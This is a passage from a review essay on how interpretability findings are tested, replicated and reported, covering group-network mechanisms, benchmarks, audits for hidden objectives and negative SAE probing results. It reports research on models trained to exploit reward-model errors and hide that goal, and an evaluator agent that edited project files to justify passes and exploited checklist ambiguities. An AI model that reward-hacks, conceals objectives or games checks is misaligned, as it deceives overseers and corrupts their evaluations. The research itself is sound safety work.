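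Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds registered in advance and rejected 13. Unlike McCann's trivial passes, these rejections are good evidence that a hypothesis could fail the thresholds. The procedure suits claims about a whole population of models, since researchers can train hundreds of small networks. Training 300 new copies of a large commercial model isn't feasible, so claims about one such model have to be tested on new inputs instead.

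### Rating whole families of methods

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to serve as a way of evaluating models, and argue that its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to do so. They rate four families of methods on these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
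| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the four families meets all three standards.

The paper gives no scoring rule for these ratings, so another reader could not derive them. Some are also hard to defend for a whole family of methods. Claims based on attention get "no" for falsifiability, yet Wang and colleagues made a falsifiable one when they predicted that the name movers would copy whichever name they attended to. SAEs get "no" for reproducibility, although the share of features that recur between training runs varies widely with the type and size of SAE. Probes get "yes", but a probe can reproducibly detect the wrong property, as when one learned to detect the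 word "banana" instead of the sentiment of a film review.

Falsifiability and predictive success are properties of particular claims. "This direction represents honesty" and "removing this direction will raise the rate of false answers by at least 20 points" could both come from the same probe, but only the second makes clear what result would refute it. So the ratings are more useful as a summary of how researchers tend to use each method than as a measure of what the method can support.

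### Two mechanisms for the same network

A dispute over small networks shows how hard it can be to choose between precise claims. Each network is given two reorderings of five objects and learns to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, which together form the symmetric group S₅, so the network has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

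Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each reordering g so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. To combine a and b, the network would compute ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) and score each possible answer c by

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. Chughtai and colleagues supported this account by analyzing the weights and outputs and by running ablations.

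*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different mechanism for the same kind of network. If the first reordering moves the object in position 5 to position k, and the second moves the object in position j to position 1, then the object from position 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when j = k. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron assigns the value 2k − 6 to the first reordering and 6 − 2j to the second. The sum is 2(k − j), which is 0 when j = k.

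The neuron also outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so it can't identify the case j = k on its own. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums, and the two outputs add up to 2|k − j|, which is 0 only when j = k. Similar neurons for all 25 pairs of positions would identify the result completely. The sets of reorderings that share such a property are called cosets.

Matrix multiplication and counting shared cosets could both solve the task, and much of the evidence fitted both accounts. Stander and colleagues showed that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation with tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) that Chughtai and colleagues had found in the outputs. Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found it only in a simple representation that records only whether a reordering is even or odd.

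Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each neuron's values come from a single representation, and Stander and colleagues that these values are constant on cosets. Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together.

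Wu and colleagues' explanation starts from a set of vectors that a representation's matrices merely swap with one another. For the most common representation in S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′, and their combined score for an answer z to inputs x and y is

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where a is a fixed vector and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the reordering that changes nothing. The product bᵀb′ is then largest for pairs with b = b′, but the ReLU term removes exactly those pairs. The large values therefore never count against the right answer, because of the minus sign at the front.

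This account also explained a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' results. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common representation, which therefore needs at least 25 neurons, and 10 for the rare one, which needs at least 100. This is evidence against explaining the difference by dimension alone, but it is not an advance prediction, because Wu and colleagues already knew about the puzzle.

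The experiments differed in how much they decided:

| Experiment | Result | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons whose values do not concentrate on cosets | No change in accuracy in 126 of 128 models | The remaining neurons do the task, though both early accounts could describe them |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values, or of both | 0% accuracy for one, 100% for both | The two values need to cancel |
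| Replace each neuron's ReLU with the absolute value | 100% accuracy and a much lower loss | The coset account predicts this; Stander and colleagues found that the matrix account does not |
| Repeat the coset interventions on a model where the coset account cannot hold | Results in the same direction | Passing these interventions is weak evidence for the coset account |
| Turn the explanation into a proof of accuracy | Average guarantee of 0% from cosets and 50.4% from the new account | The new account closely describes about half the models |

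Repeating the interventions on a model without the coset mechanism provided a baseline. Without that baseline, a reader could easily take the second and third rows as confirming the whole coset account. Stander and colleagues had described their work as a complete reverse engineering of the network, and their interventions came out largely as they predicted.

For the proofs, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. If this network scores the right answer at least 10 points above every wrong answer, and the real network's margins differ from these by at most 4, the real network must also be right. This method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, and it took about a third of the time needed to run every input.

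The guarantee was 0% for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation, either because the vector a varied between neurons or because neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The failed proofs thus uncovered real gaps in the explanation. But a failed proof does not by itself refute an account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of Wu and colleagues' choices may have been too pessimistic. The 0% for cosets therefore shows only that they could not derive a useful guarantee from that account, and it remains possible that someone else could.

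### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Nobody knew the right answer for the group networks in advance, so researchers had to argue for each new account. If researchers build the mechanism themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. In a well-known precedent from neuroscience, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated chip from an early home computer. Removing certain transistors stopped one video game from starting but not the others. These transistors perform general operations that the game happens to need, but a researcher might conclude from this result that they are specific to the game.

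Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr in 2023. It compiles a program written in a simple language into a transformer's weights, so the researcher knows what every component does. The circuits that passed the strictest of Shi and colleagues' tests came from two such models. But compiled weights look very different from learned ones. Most compiled weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations, which makes the mechanism easier to find.

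*InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, tries to make the test more realistic by training the network. The researchers decide which component should hold each variable of an algorithm. During training they swap activations between inputs, as in an interchange intervention, and penalise the network when its output differs from the algorithm's or when components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. The benchmark includes a model trained to do a version of the Mary and John task.

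A researcher who knows the true circuit can count a method's errors. If the true circuit has 20 connections and a method reports 25, of which 15 are right, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Faithfulness scores don't measure precision or recall, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output while using the wrong connections.

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses four tasks and five models to compare how well methods find circuits and, separately, how well they find the variables of a proposed algorithm. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or trained a mask to select connections. DAS was best at finding variables, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for this purpose.

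Most of MIB's models learned their tasks through ordinary training, so their true mechanisms are unknown and the benchmark has to score methods by the effects of interventions. This favours DAS somewhat, because DAS trains on the kind of intervention used for scoring. The SAE result is harder to dismiss, since a useful set of features should make a variable easier to find than it is among raw neurons.

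### Finding a hidden objective

In a larger test, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a goal in a language model instead of a circuit. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned about a list of supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then learned to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than separate habits.

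Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

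Automated auditors allow many more trials. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an AI agent with similar tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, extends this to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The auditing agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and read its answers. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not improve the agent's results. A tool can therefore reveal the right information in a test without helping an auditor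 reach the right conclusion.

### How natural a built-in mechanism is

Researchers who design tests with known answers face a dilemma. They cannot be sure which mechanism a network learned through ordinary training, as the group networks showed. They can force a network to learn a particular mechanism, but the result may differ from anything ordinary training would produce.

*AuditBench* reports that hidden behaviours were easier to find when the models had learned them from documents describing the behaviour than from examples of it. Further training the models not to confess made the audits harder still. An auditor's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers installed the behaviour, and no one knows which method best resembles how a harmful objective might arise by accident.

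InterpBench's training has a similar effect on circuits. It penalises any influence from outside the intended circuit, which discourages the backup components that complicate ablations in GPT-2. A method that misses backup components could do well on InterpBench and badly on an ordinary model.

McCann raises a different objection to compiled transformers, namely that a compiled program contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be what a trained model does. This is a good reason not to treat the program as a description of the trained model, but not a reason to avoid testing a method on the compiled transformer itself, where the program is the right answer by construction.

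Because built-in mechanisms are probably easier to find, a method's failure to find them is more informative than its success. Suppose a reliable method would pass such a test 95% of the time and an unreliable one 60%. A pass multiplies the odds that the method is reliable by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

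## Reproducing and replicating interpretability findings

Other researchers check a finding about an ordinary network, whose mechanisms nobody built in, by trying to get the same result again. In a discussion of animal cognition research, Boyle (2021) distinguishes direct replication from conceptual replication. Direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible to see whether the result was reliable, while conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by other means. Extensions test how widely the effect holds.

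Interpretability researchers can also run the same experiment on an exact copy of the network. That makes four questions, and answering each one requires the original researchers to release something different.

| Question | What changes | What the original researchers need to release |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run and give the reported numbers? | Nothing | Model weights, prompts, random seeds, software versions, trained dictionaries and probes, and the code for interventions and scoring |
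| Does a new implementation agree? | The code | Weights, prompts, and a method written out in full, including layers, word positions, replacement values and cut-offs |
| Does the finding hold for other prompts? | The prompts | Weights, the rule for writing and selecting prompts, and the original dictionary or circuit, so that nobody refits it to the new prompts |
| Does it hold for other models? | The model | A rule for finding the matching components in a new model, and the result that would count as a match |

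A finding can pass one kind of replication check and fail another. If a script patches the word next to the intended one, rerunning it will give exactly the published numbers, and the mistake will be found only when someone writes new code. A circuit can also exist in GPT-2 but not in Llama. A failed replication is therefore hard to interpret unless the writer says what changed.

Researchers should share their trained dictionaries because sparse autoencoder (SAE) features vary with the random seed. Circuits vary with the sample of prompts, so a replication should state beforehand how closely its circuit must match the original to count as successful.

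If a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can check the model's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. A user can ask a closed model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, as in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, but only the company can swap the model's Texas features for California ones. The usual alternative is to try the experiment on an open model. If the result doesn't appear there, the original finding may be wrong, or the two models may differ.

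*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's work on SAEs using open SAEs for Llama 3.1. It reproduced the basic results of extracting features and steering the model with them (adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the output). But the steering was fragile. Its success depended on the layer, the strength and the context, which a demonstration with one well-chosen layer and strength would have hidden.

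### A result that held on one open model and failed on another

In 2025, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's models can sometimes detect a concept that a researcher has injected into their activations. The researcher adds the concept's direction, tells the model that injected "thoughts" are possible, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about.

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, repeated the experiment on Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model detected and named the concept in 20% of trials, the same rate Anthropic had reported. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt on a model from the same family that is about 50 times as large. The larger model succeeded in 0 of 400 trials, and trying four layers and a fine grid of injection strengths made no difference. It also raised no false alarms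 in 80 trials.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two replications. If each trial had an independent 20% chance of success, the probability of 400 failures in a row would be 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. Also assuming independence, 0 successes in 400 trials implies a true success rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence.

The post on the larger model tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's own post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) in its largest models. Hahami and colleagues' result counts against this, since their model was small and had Meta's post-training. It seems more likely that the two replications differed in some detail of the prompts, the injection or the scoring. Hahami and colleagues replicated the finding in a new model, but its performance collapsed when they used prompts for closely related tasks, such as picking the injected concept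 from a list.

Replicating a result does not establish what it means. The post *Introspection or confusion?* reports that it is easy to reproduce the effect in small open models, which answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but attributes it to the general disturbance from the injection. *Introspection or entropy?* also reproduced the effect in open models, and added a control that tests whether injecting a concept makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions too. If it does, a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts is not evidence that the model detected anything. The post concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

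Researchers who had run similar experiments objected in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?* that the injection stayed on while the model wrote its answer, where it could push the concept's name directly into the text. They found this by checking the code, and could not have settled the point if the code had been unavailable. In their own experiments, they injected the concept earlier in the conversation and stopped the injection before the model replied. The larger disagreement is harder to settle because neither side had tested an Anthropic model. A commenter on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* wrote that the decisive experiment would use Claude, and "only someone at Anthropic could run it".

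### A team for replications

Much of the work on reproducing and replicating interpretability findings appears in blog posts and comments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues that such results are easily lost because they are scattered across forum posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages. It proposes a shared platform where anyone can add reproductions, replications and criticism after a paper comes out. It also mentions Second Look Research, a group that aims to be a central producer of open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research.

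The group's founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, describes its procedure. The group writes its own code from a paper's description and checks whether it gets the same results. It then looks for missing baselines, claims that fail a statistical test, effects that occur in only one model family, and limitations visible in the code but not mentioned in the paper. If a replication fails, the group treats its own work as equally open to doubt and contacts the authors. If nobody can find the cause, it publishes what it tried and says that the implications are unclear.

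The idea grew out of a claim by zroe1, in *zroe1's Shortform*, that a paper with more than 100 upvotes on the forum LessWrong was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. Because zroe1 declined to name the paper, nobody else could check the claim. The founding document is more moderate. It predicts that plainly wrong influential papers will be rare, and that most replications will find that everything works apart from at most two very minor issues.

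The team chooses papers partly by how unlikely they seem to replicate. This is a reasonable use of limited money, since computing alone can cost thousands of dollars per paper, but the share of the team's replications that fail will be a poor guide to the field as a whole. In an early result, the team found that Google's findings on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5. Those experiments use text that the model writes rather than its activations, so outsiders can run them on a closed model.

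### Agents that rerun the experiments

Replication takes a lot of skilled labour, which is one reason to automate it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them done by another AI agent.

| Who did the research | Topics |
|---|---|
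| An AI agent, repeating known work | The Mary and John task, acronyms, greater-than, docstrings, gendered pronouns, copy suppression, induction, modular addition, balanced brackets, the largest number in a list |
| An AI agent, on open questions | Sarcasm, multilingual instructions, unanswerable questions, uncertainty, typing errors, personas, inevitability, irreversible events, moral judgement, counting |
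| Human researchers | Filter heads, hallucinations in financial answers, vector arithmetic, universal neurons, a chess network, relations between facts, function vectors, concept erasure, belief tracking, editing facts |

The evaluator receives a project's plan, code, data and report. Separate agents then check three things:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions follow from the results, and does the code carry out the plan?
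- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run correctly, and does a fresh replication give the same conclusions and come within 5% of the reported numbers?
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model and one new input, and does any new method work on a similar task?

Each check is pass or fail. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

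More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The first figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible, because one of the checks is for redundant code, which has no bearing on whether a result is right, and the scoring rule is strict. With ten checks and three runs, an evaluator that wrongly failed a check 2% of the time would find a fault in 45% of flawless projects if its errors were independent (1 − 0.98³⁰). The average pass rate for individual checks was about 75% for the agent's projects and 79% for the human ones.

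None of the AI agent's 20 projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty, while six of the ten human projects did. The human project on concept erasure was missing the code for training the probes and for testing the method against attacks, although the paper reported results for both. In the project on belief tracking, one notebook file was broken and would not open.

In its report on the Mary and John task, the AI agent claimed that the results "strongly" supported the circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the original performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding from its training data. In the agent's project on unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

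In the acronym project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, and the replication got 0.72. The agent used only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this, while the replication used all of them. If 0.66 is an ordinary correlation across examples, its 95% interval with 20 examples is roughly 0.31 to 0.85, so the two values are compatible. The agent's failure to disclose which examples it used is a more serious fault than the difference of 0.06.

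### Agreement with human reviewers

Three human experts who co-wrote the paper applied the same checklists, with one expert per project. They averaged 2.2 hours per project, whereas the evaluator usually took under 30 minutes for the AI agent's projects and about an hour for the human projects. The experts and the evaluator agreed on 86.4% of items for the repeated studies and 80.5% for each of the other two groups.

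Two reviewers who each passed a random three-quarters of the items would agree on 62.5% of them by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). The evaluator's agreement, above 80%, was clearly better than that, but by a smaller margin than it first appears. Agreement rose to 89.4% when items counted as failed only if they failed in at least two of the three runs.

The humans found 87 failures, and the evaluator caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the humans had missed, mostly about reproducibility. The experts rated the quality of its judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they gave these ratings after reading its reasons, and no second expert checked them. Some of the 51 also come from different readings of the checklist. On redundant code, for example, the humans and the evaluator agreed only 30–40% of the time.

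Humans found 20 failures that the evaluator missed. In one project, the agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over all the tasks, but a human noticed that it came from the translation task alone.

Bai and colleagues also tested one version of the evaluator that couldn't run code and another that had only the written report. Agreement with the humans fell to about 45% on average, mainly because these versions marked too many items as failed. This is good evidence that an automated reviewer needs to run the experiments.

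### Testing a claim without seeing the paper

An agent that reruns a project's code can inherit the original researchers' mistakes. In *Mechanist*, Mengru Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems only the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the paper or its code. This tests whether a new implementation agrees with the original finding, but it is harder than reimplementing a known method because the systems had to design and run their own experiments.

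The researchers compared their own system, Mechanist, with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Three human experts and two language models scored all 48 attempts on data use, experimental design, execution and analysis. The human scores for Mechanist ranged from 83.3% for design to 92.2% for execution, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist. In one case, Mechanist used the steering method that the experiment required, while Claude Code substituted a different one. Mechanist also chose its steering strength using separate data, whereas Claude Code used a fixed value.

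Mechanist's developers ran this comparison and chose the papers and scoring rules. With 16 papers across nine topics, at least two topics have only one paper, so the comparisons by topic are weak evidence. The human judges put Mechanist first in all nine topics, but the language-model evaluation put it first in only five.

The scores measure how reliably a system carried out its experiments, so 87% does not mean that 87% of the claims held up. A system could score well by carefully refuting a claim. However, one criterion is whether the final interpretation matches the original paper or plausibly explains the difference, so agreeing with the paper is the easier way to get credit.

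Even when a paper is withheld from a system, the language model may have been trained on it. Mechanist also uses a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies to generate hypotheses, so a clean test would have to exclude the 16 papers from that database.

### An agent that finds what it was told to find

An agent that knows which claim it is testing can keep trying analyses until one agrees. To check whether a set of components stores a person's profession, it might try three layers, three kinds of ablation and two output measures, which makes 18 analyses. If the claim is false and each analysis has an independent 5% chance of supporting it anyway, the chance that at least one does is

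1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60%

An agent that stops at the first supportive result will report it with code that runs and numbers that anyone can reproduce. Rerunning the code will not expose the problem, because the code omits the failed analyses. If the claim started at even odds, and the agent would always find support for a true claim and had a 60% chance of finding it for a false one, the report raises the claim's probability to only 1 / (1 + 0.60) = 62%. A single analysis fixed in advance, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, would raise it to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%.

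An agent can produce misleading results without intending to. It may reasonably treat a result that doesn't support its hypothesis as a sign of a bug, fix something and try again, but it has no reason to look for bugs when the result is supportive. Mechanist's workflow stops when a result seems reliable and robust, and otherwise revises the hypothesis or the experiment until a budget runs out. That suits exploration, but a test of a specific claim needs to report the number of revisions alongside the result.

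Bai and colleagues saw a more direct form of the problem. In early runs, their evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a fail. They added several safeguards:

- The replicating agent sees the plan and the code but not the report, and a separate agent compares the results.
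- The evaluator cannot change the original files, and version control records any attempt.
- When it looks for a new model or dataset on which a finding holds, it gets at most three tries.

Bai and colleagues report that stricter instructions nearly eliminated the edits. The other safeguards have gaps. The plan still contains the hypothesis, and an agent may remember the result of a famous study. Requiring only one success in three tries is also lenient, since an example that works by luck half the time would pass in 87.5% of cases. Bai and colleagues measured how much worse the evaluator performs when it cannot run code, but they did not measure how much hiding the report helps.

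As a different safeguard, Mechanist retests supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models. This makes a lucky result less likely to survive, provided that the system reports failed retests as well as successful ones.

Neither study's scores measure how often an agent confirms a false claim. Researchers could measure this by giving the agent a mix of published claims and altered ones, such as claims that name the wrong layer or reverse the direction of an effect, without telling it which are which. If the agent reported support for 90% of the published claims and 70% of the altered ones, its support would be only weak evidence that a claim is true.

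## How negative and null results are reported

An agent's support for a claim means little if the agent would probably have reported support anyway. The same problem affects a whole literature: if researchers publish their successes and leave out their failures, readers can't tell how much a published success is worth. Readers also need to know what kind of failure a study reports. Suppose a paper claims that probes built on SAE units detect lies better than ordinary probes. Later work could count against it in several ways:

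| Outcome | What later researchers find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Null result | No detectable difference between the two kinds of probe | If the margin of error is 1 point, any advantage is small; if it is 15 points, a large advantage is still possible |
| Failed method | SAE probes do clearly worse on a new task | They are a poor choice for that task, but the original result may be right |
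| Failed replication | Repeating the original experiment shows no advantage | The original result may be wrong, or the repeat may differ in some detail |
| Refutation | The SAE probes had trained on some of the test examples, and the advantage disappears without them | The reported advantage was an error |

All of these except the null result are negative results, because something fails a test that researchers expected it to pass.

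### What selective reporting does to a literature

Imagine that researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and that their tests detect 80% of the true ones. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of positive findings that are true then depends on how often a false hypothesis passes:

| | 5% of false hypotheses pass | 30% of false hypotheses pass |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 16 | 16 |
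| False hypotheses that pass | 4 | 24 |
| Positive findings | 20 | 40 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 80% | 40% |

The false-positive rate can reach 30% without any dishonesty, for example if a researcher tries seven independent analyses at the 5% level and reports whichever one gives a significant result.

Publishing the negative results would not change the shares in the table, but it would let readers see attempts that contradict each other. If three teams independently test the same false hypothesis at the 5% level, there is a 14% chance that at least one gets a positive result. In that case, the full record would probably be one success and two failures, but readers who see only positive results would find just the success.

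It is hard to say how strong this bias is in interpretability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that there were "surprisingly few" negative results on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of two: SAE units separated geographic facts less well than neurons did, and SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. This is an informed impression, but measuring publication bias would require knowing how many studies researchers had started as well as how many they had published. In medicine, registries of clinical trials make that possible.

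### DeepMind's test of SAEs on a practical task

The best-known negative result on SAEs came from a team that had invested heavily in them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a forum post with findings they did not consider a good fit for a paper. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the team could not check SAEs against them directly. They reasoned that SAEs, if a real advance, should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

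The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are added texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The team trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another with different sources and tricks:

| | Training | New test |
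|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (harmless instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), harmless prompts that look toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Harmless requests about a harmful text | Count its words, or ignore it in a list of instructions | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
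| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The team expected probes built on a few SAE units to do better on the new test. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that separate the training prompts for irrelevant reasons. A probe limited to a few meaningful units should be less likely to rely on such directions.

The results were the opposite. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary probe had an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the new test. Probes using a single SAE unit did not fit the training data. With about 20 units, they fitted it and worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

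The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on the new test. A fall from 0.999 to 0.951 would mean that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 49 of every 1,000 pairs instead of 1.

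SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. Alpaca contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so one of the SAE units that best separated the two training sets was a unit that responded to question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probes too, which could otherwise have learned to detect question marks, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

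The same post reports null results from several ways of adapting the SAEs to chat data. The team found little systematic difference between the methods, but thought their set-up might be too noisy to reveal one, so these results don't show that the choice of method is unimportant.

After this project, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and moved to other subjects, such as comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they kept SAEs as a tool. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also relied on negative results from other groups and on known flaws such as feature absorption.

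The team was less certain about why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs might have missed the right concepts or learned them badly. An SAE might also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. In hindsight, the team doubted whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this test. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The result is strong evidence that these SAEs were worse than a linear probe at this task, but weak evidence about the cause.

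### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task could be unusually bad for SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their main experiments also used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

One study measured the benefit of adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the set. When data was plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

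SAE probes had seemed more likely to help under difficult conditions, so the researchers also tried small training sets (down to two examples), unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, they often did worse. For example, one unit scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

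These results conflict with an earlier Anthropic report that SAE probes had a slight advantage. Anthropic used one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues, who had no access to it, couldn't rule out that it was one of the rare datasets that favour SAEs. They also found another possible explanation, which is that Anthropic's probes used each SAE unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the SAE probes in their own main experiments used only the activations at the last token.

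| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both methods read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes read the whole text, ordinary probes the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can read the whole text | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving SAE probes more text. The paper's text mentions 60 datasets for this experiment, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60. They would fit 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. If the total was 46, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets.

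The paper also has a result more favourable to SAEs than its conclusion suggests. One SAE unit responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labels as grammatical. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those disputed sentences, the unit agreed with the panel more often than an ordinary probe did. However, the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the unit must have done worse on the rest. An ordinary probe could also find mislabelled sentences.

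### A positive result that its authors reversed

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels published a forum post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", based on a two-week project with over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods in 27% of cases overall and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers corrupted many of the labels, SAE probes beat them more than 60% of the time. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

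The two researchers later changed the title and added a note at the top that their results were now "substantially more negative". *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

Some of the reversal probably comes from how the researchers chose and summarised results. In the forum post, they compared SAEs of several sizes by how often each beat the ordinary methods on the test data, then used the winner in the other experiments. The paper warns that choosing an SAE by its test score can create a false advantage, and it uses validation data instead. The measure also changed. A method that wins 27% of the time helps only if a researcher can tell in advance when to use it, which the paper's procedure tests.

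DeepMind's post repeats the original claim after it had been corrected. It cites the later paper for the finding that SAE probes have an advantage when labels are highly corrupted, and perhaps when data is scarce. That matches the forum post better than the paper, in which SAEs showed no meaningful improvement at any level of corruption or scarcity.

### Whether probing is a fair test of SAEs

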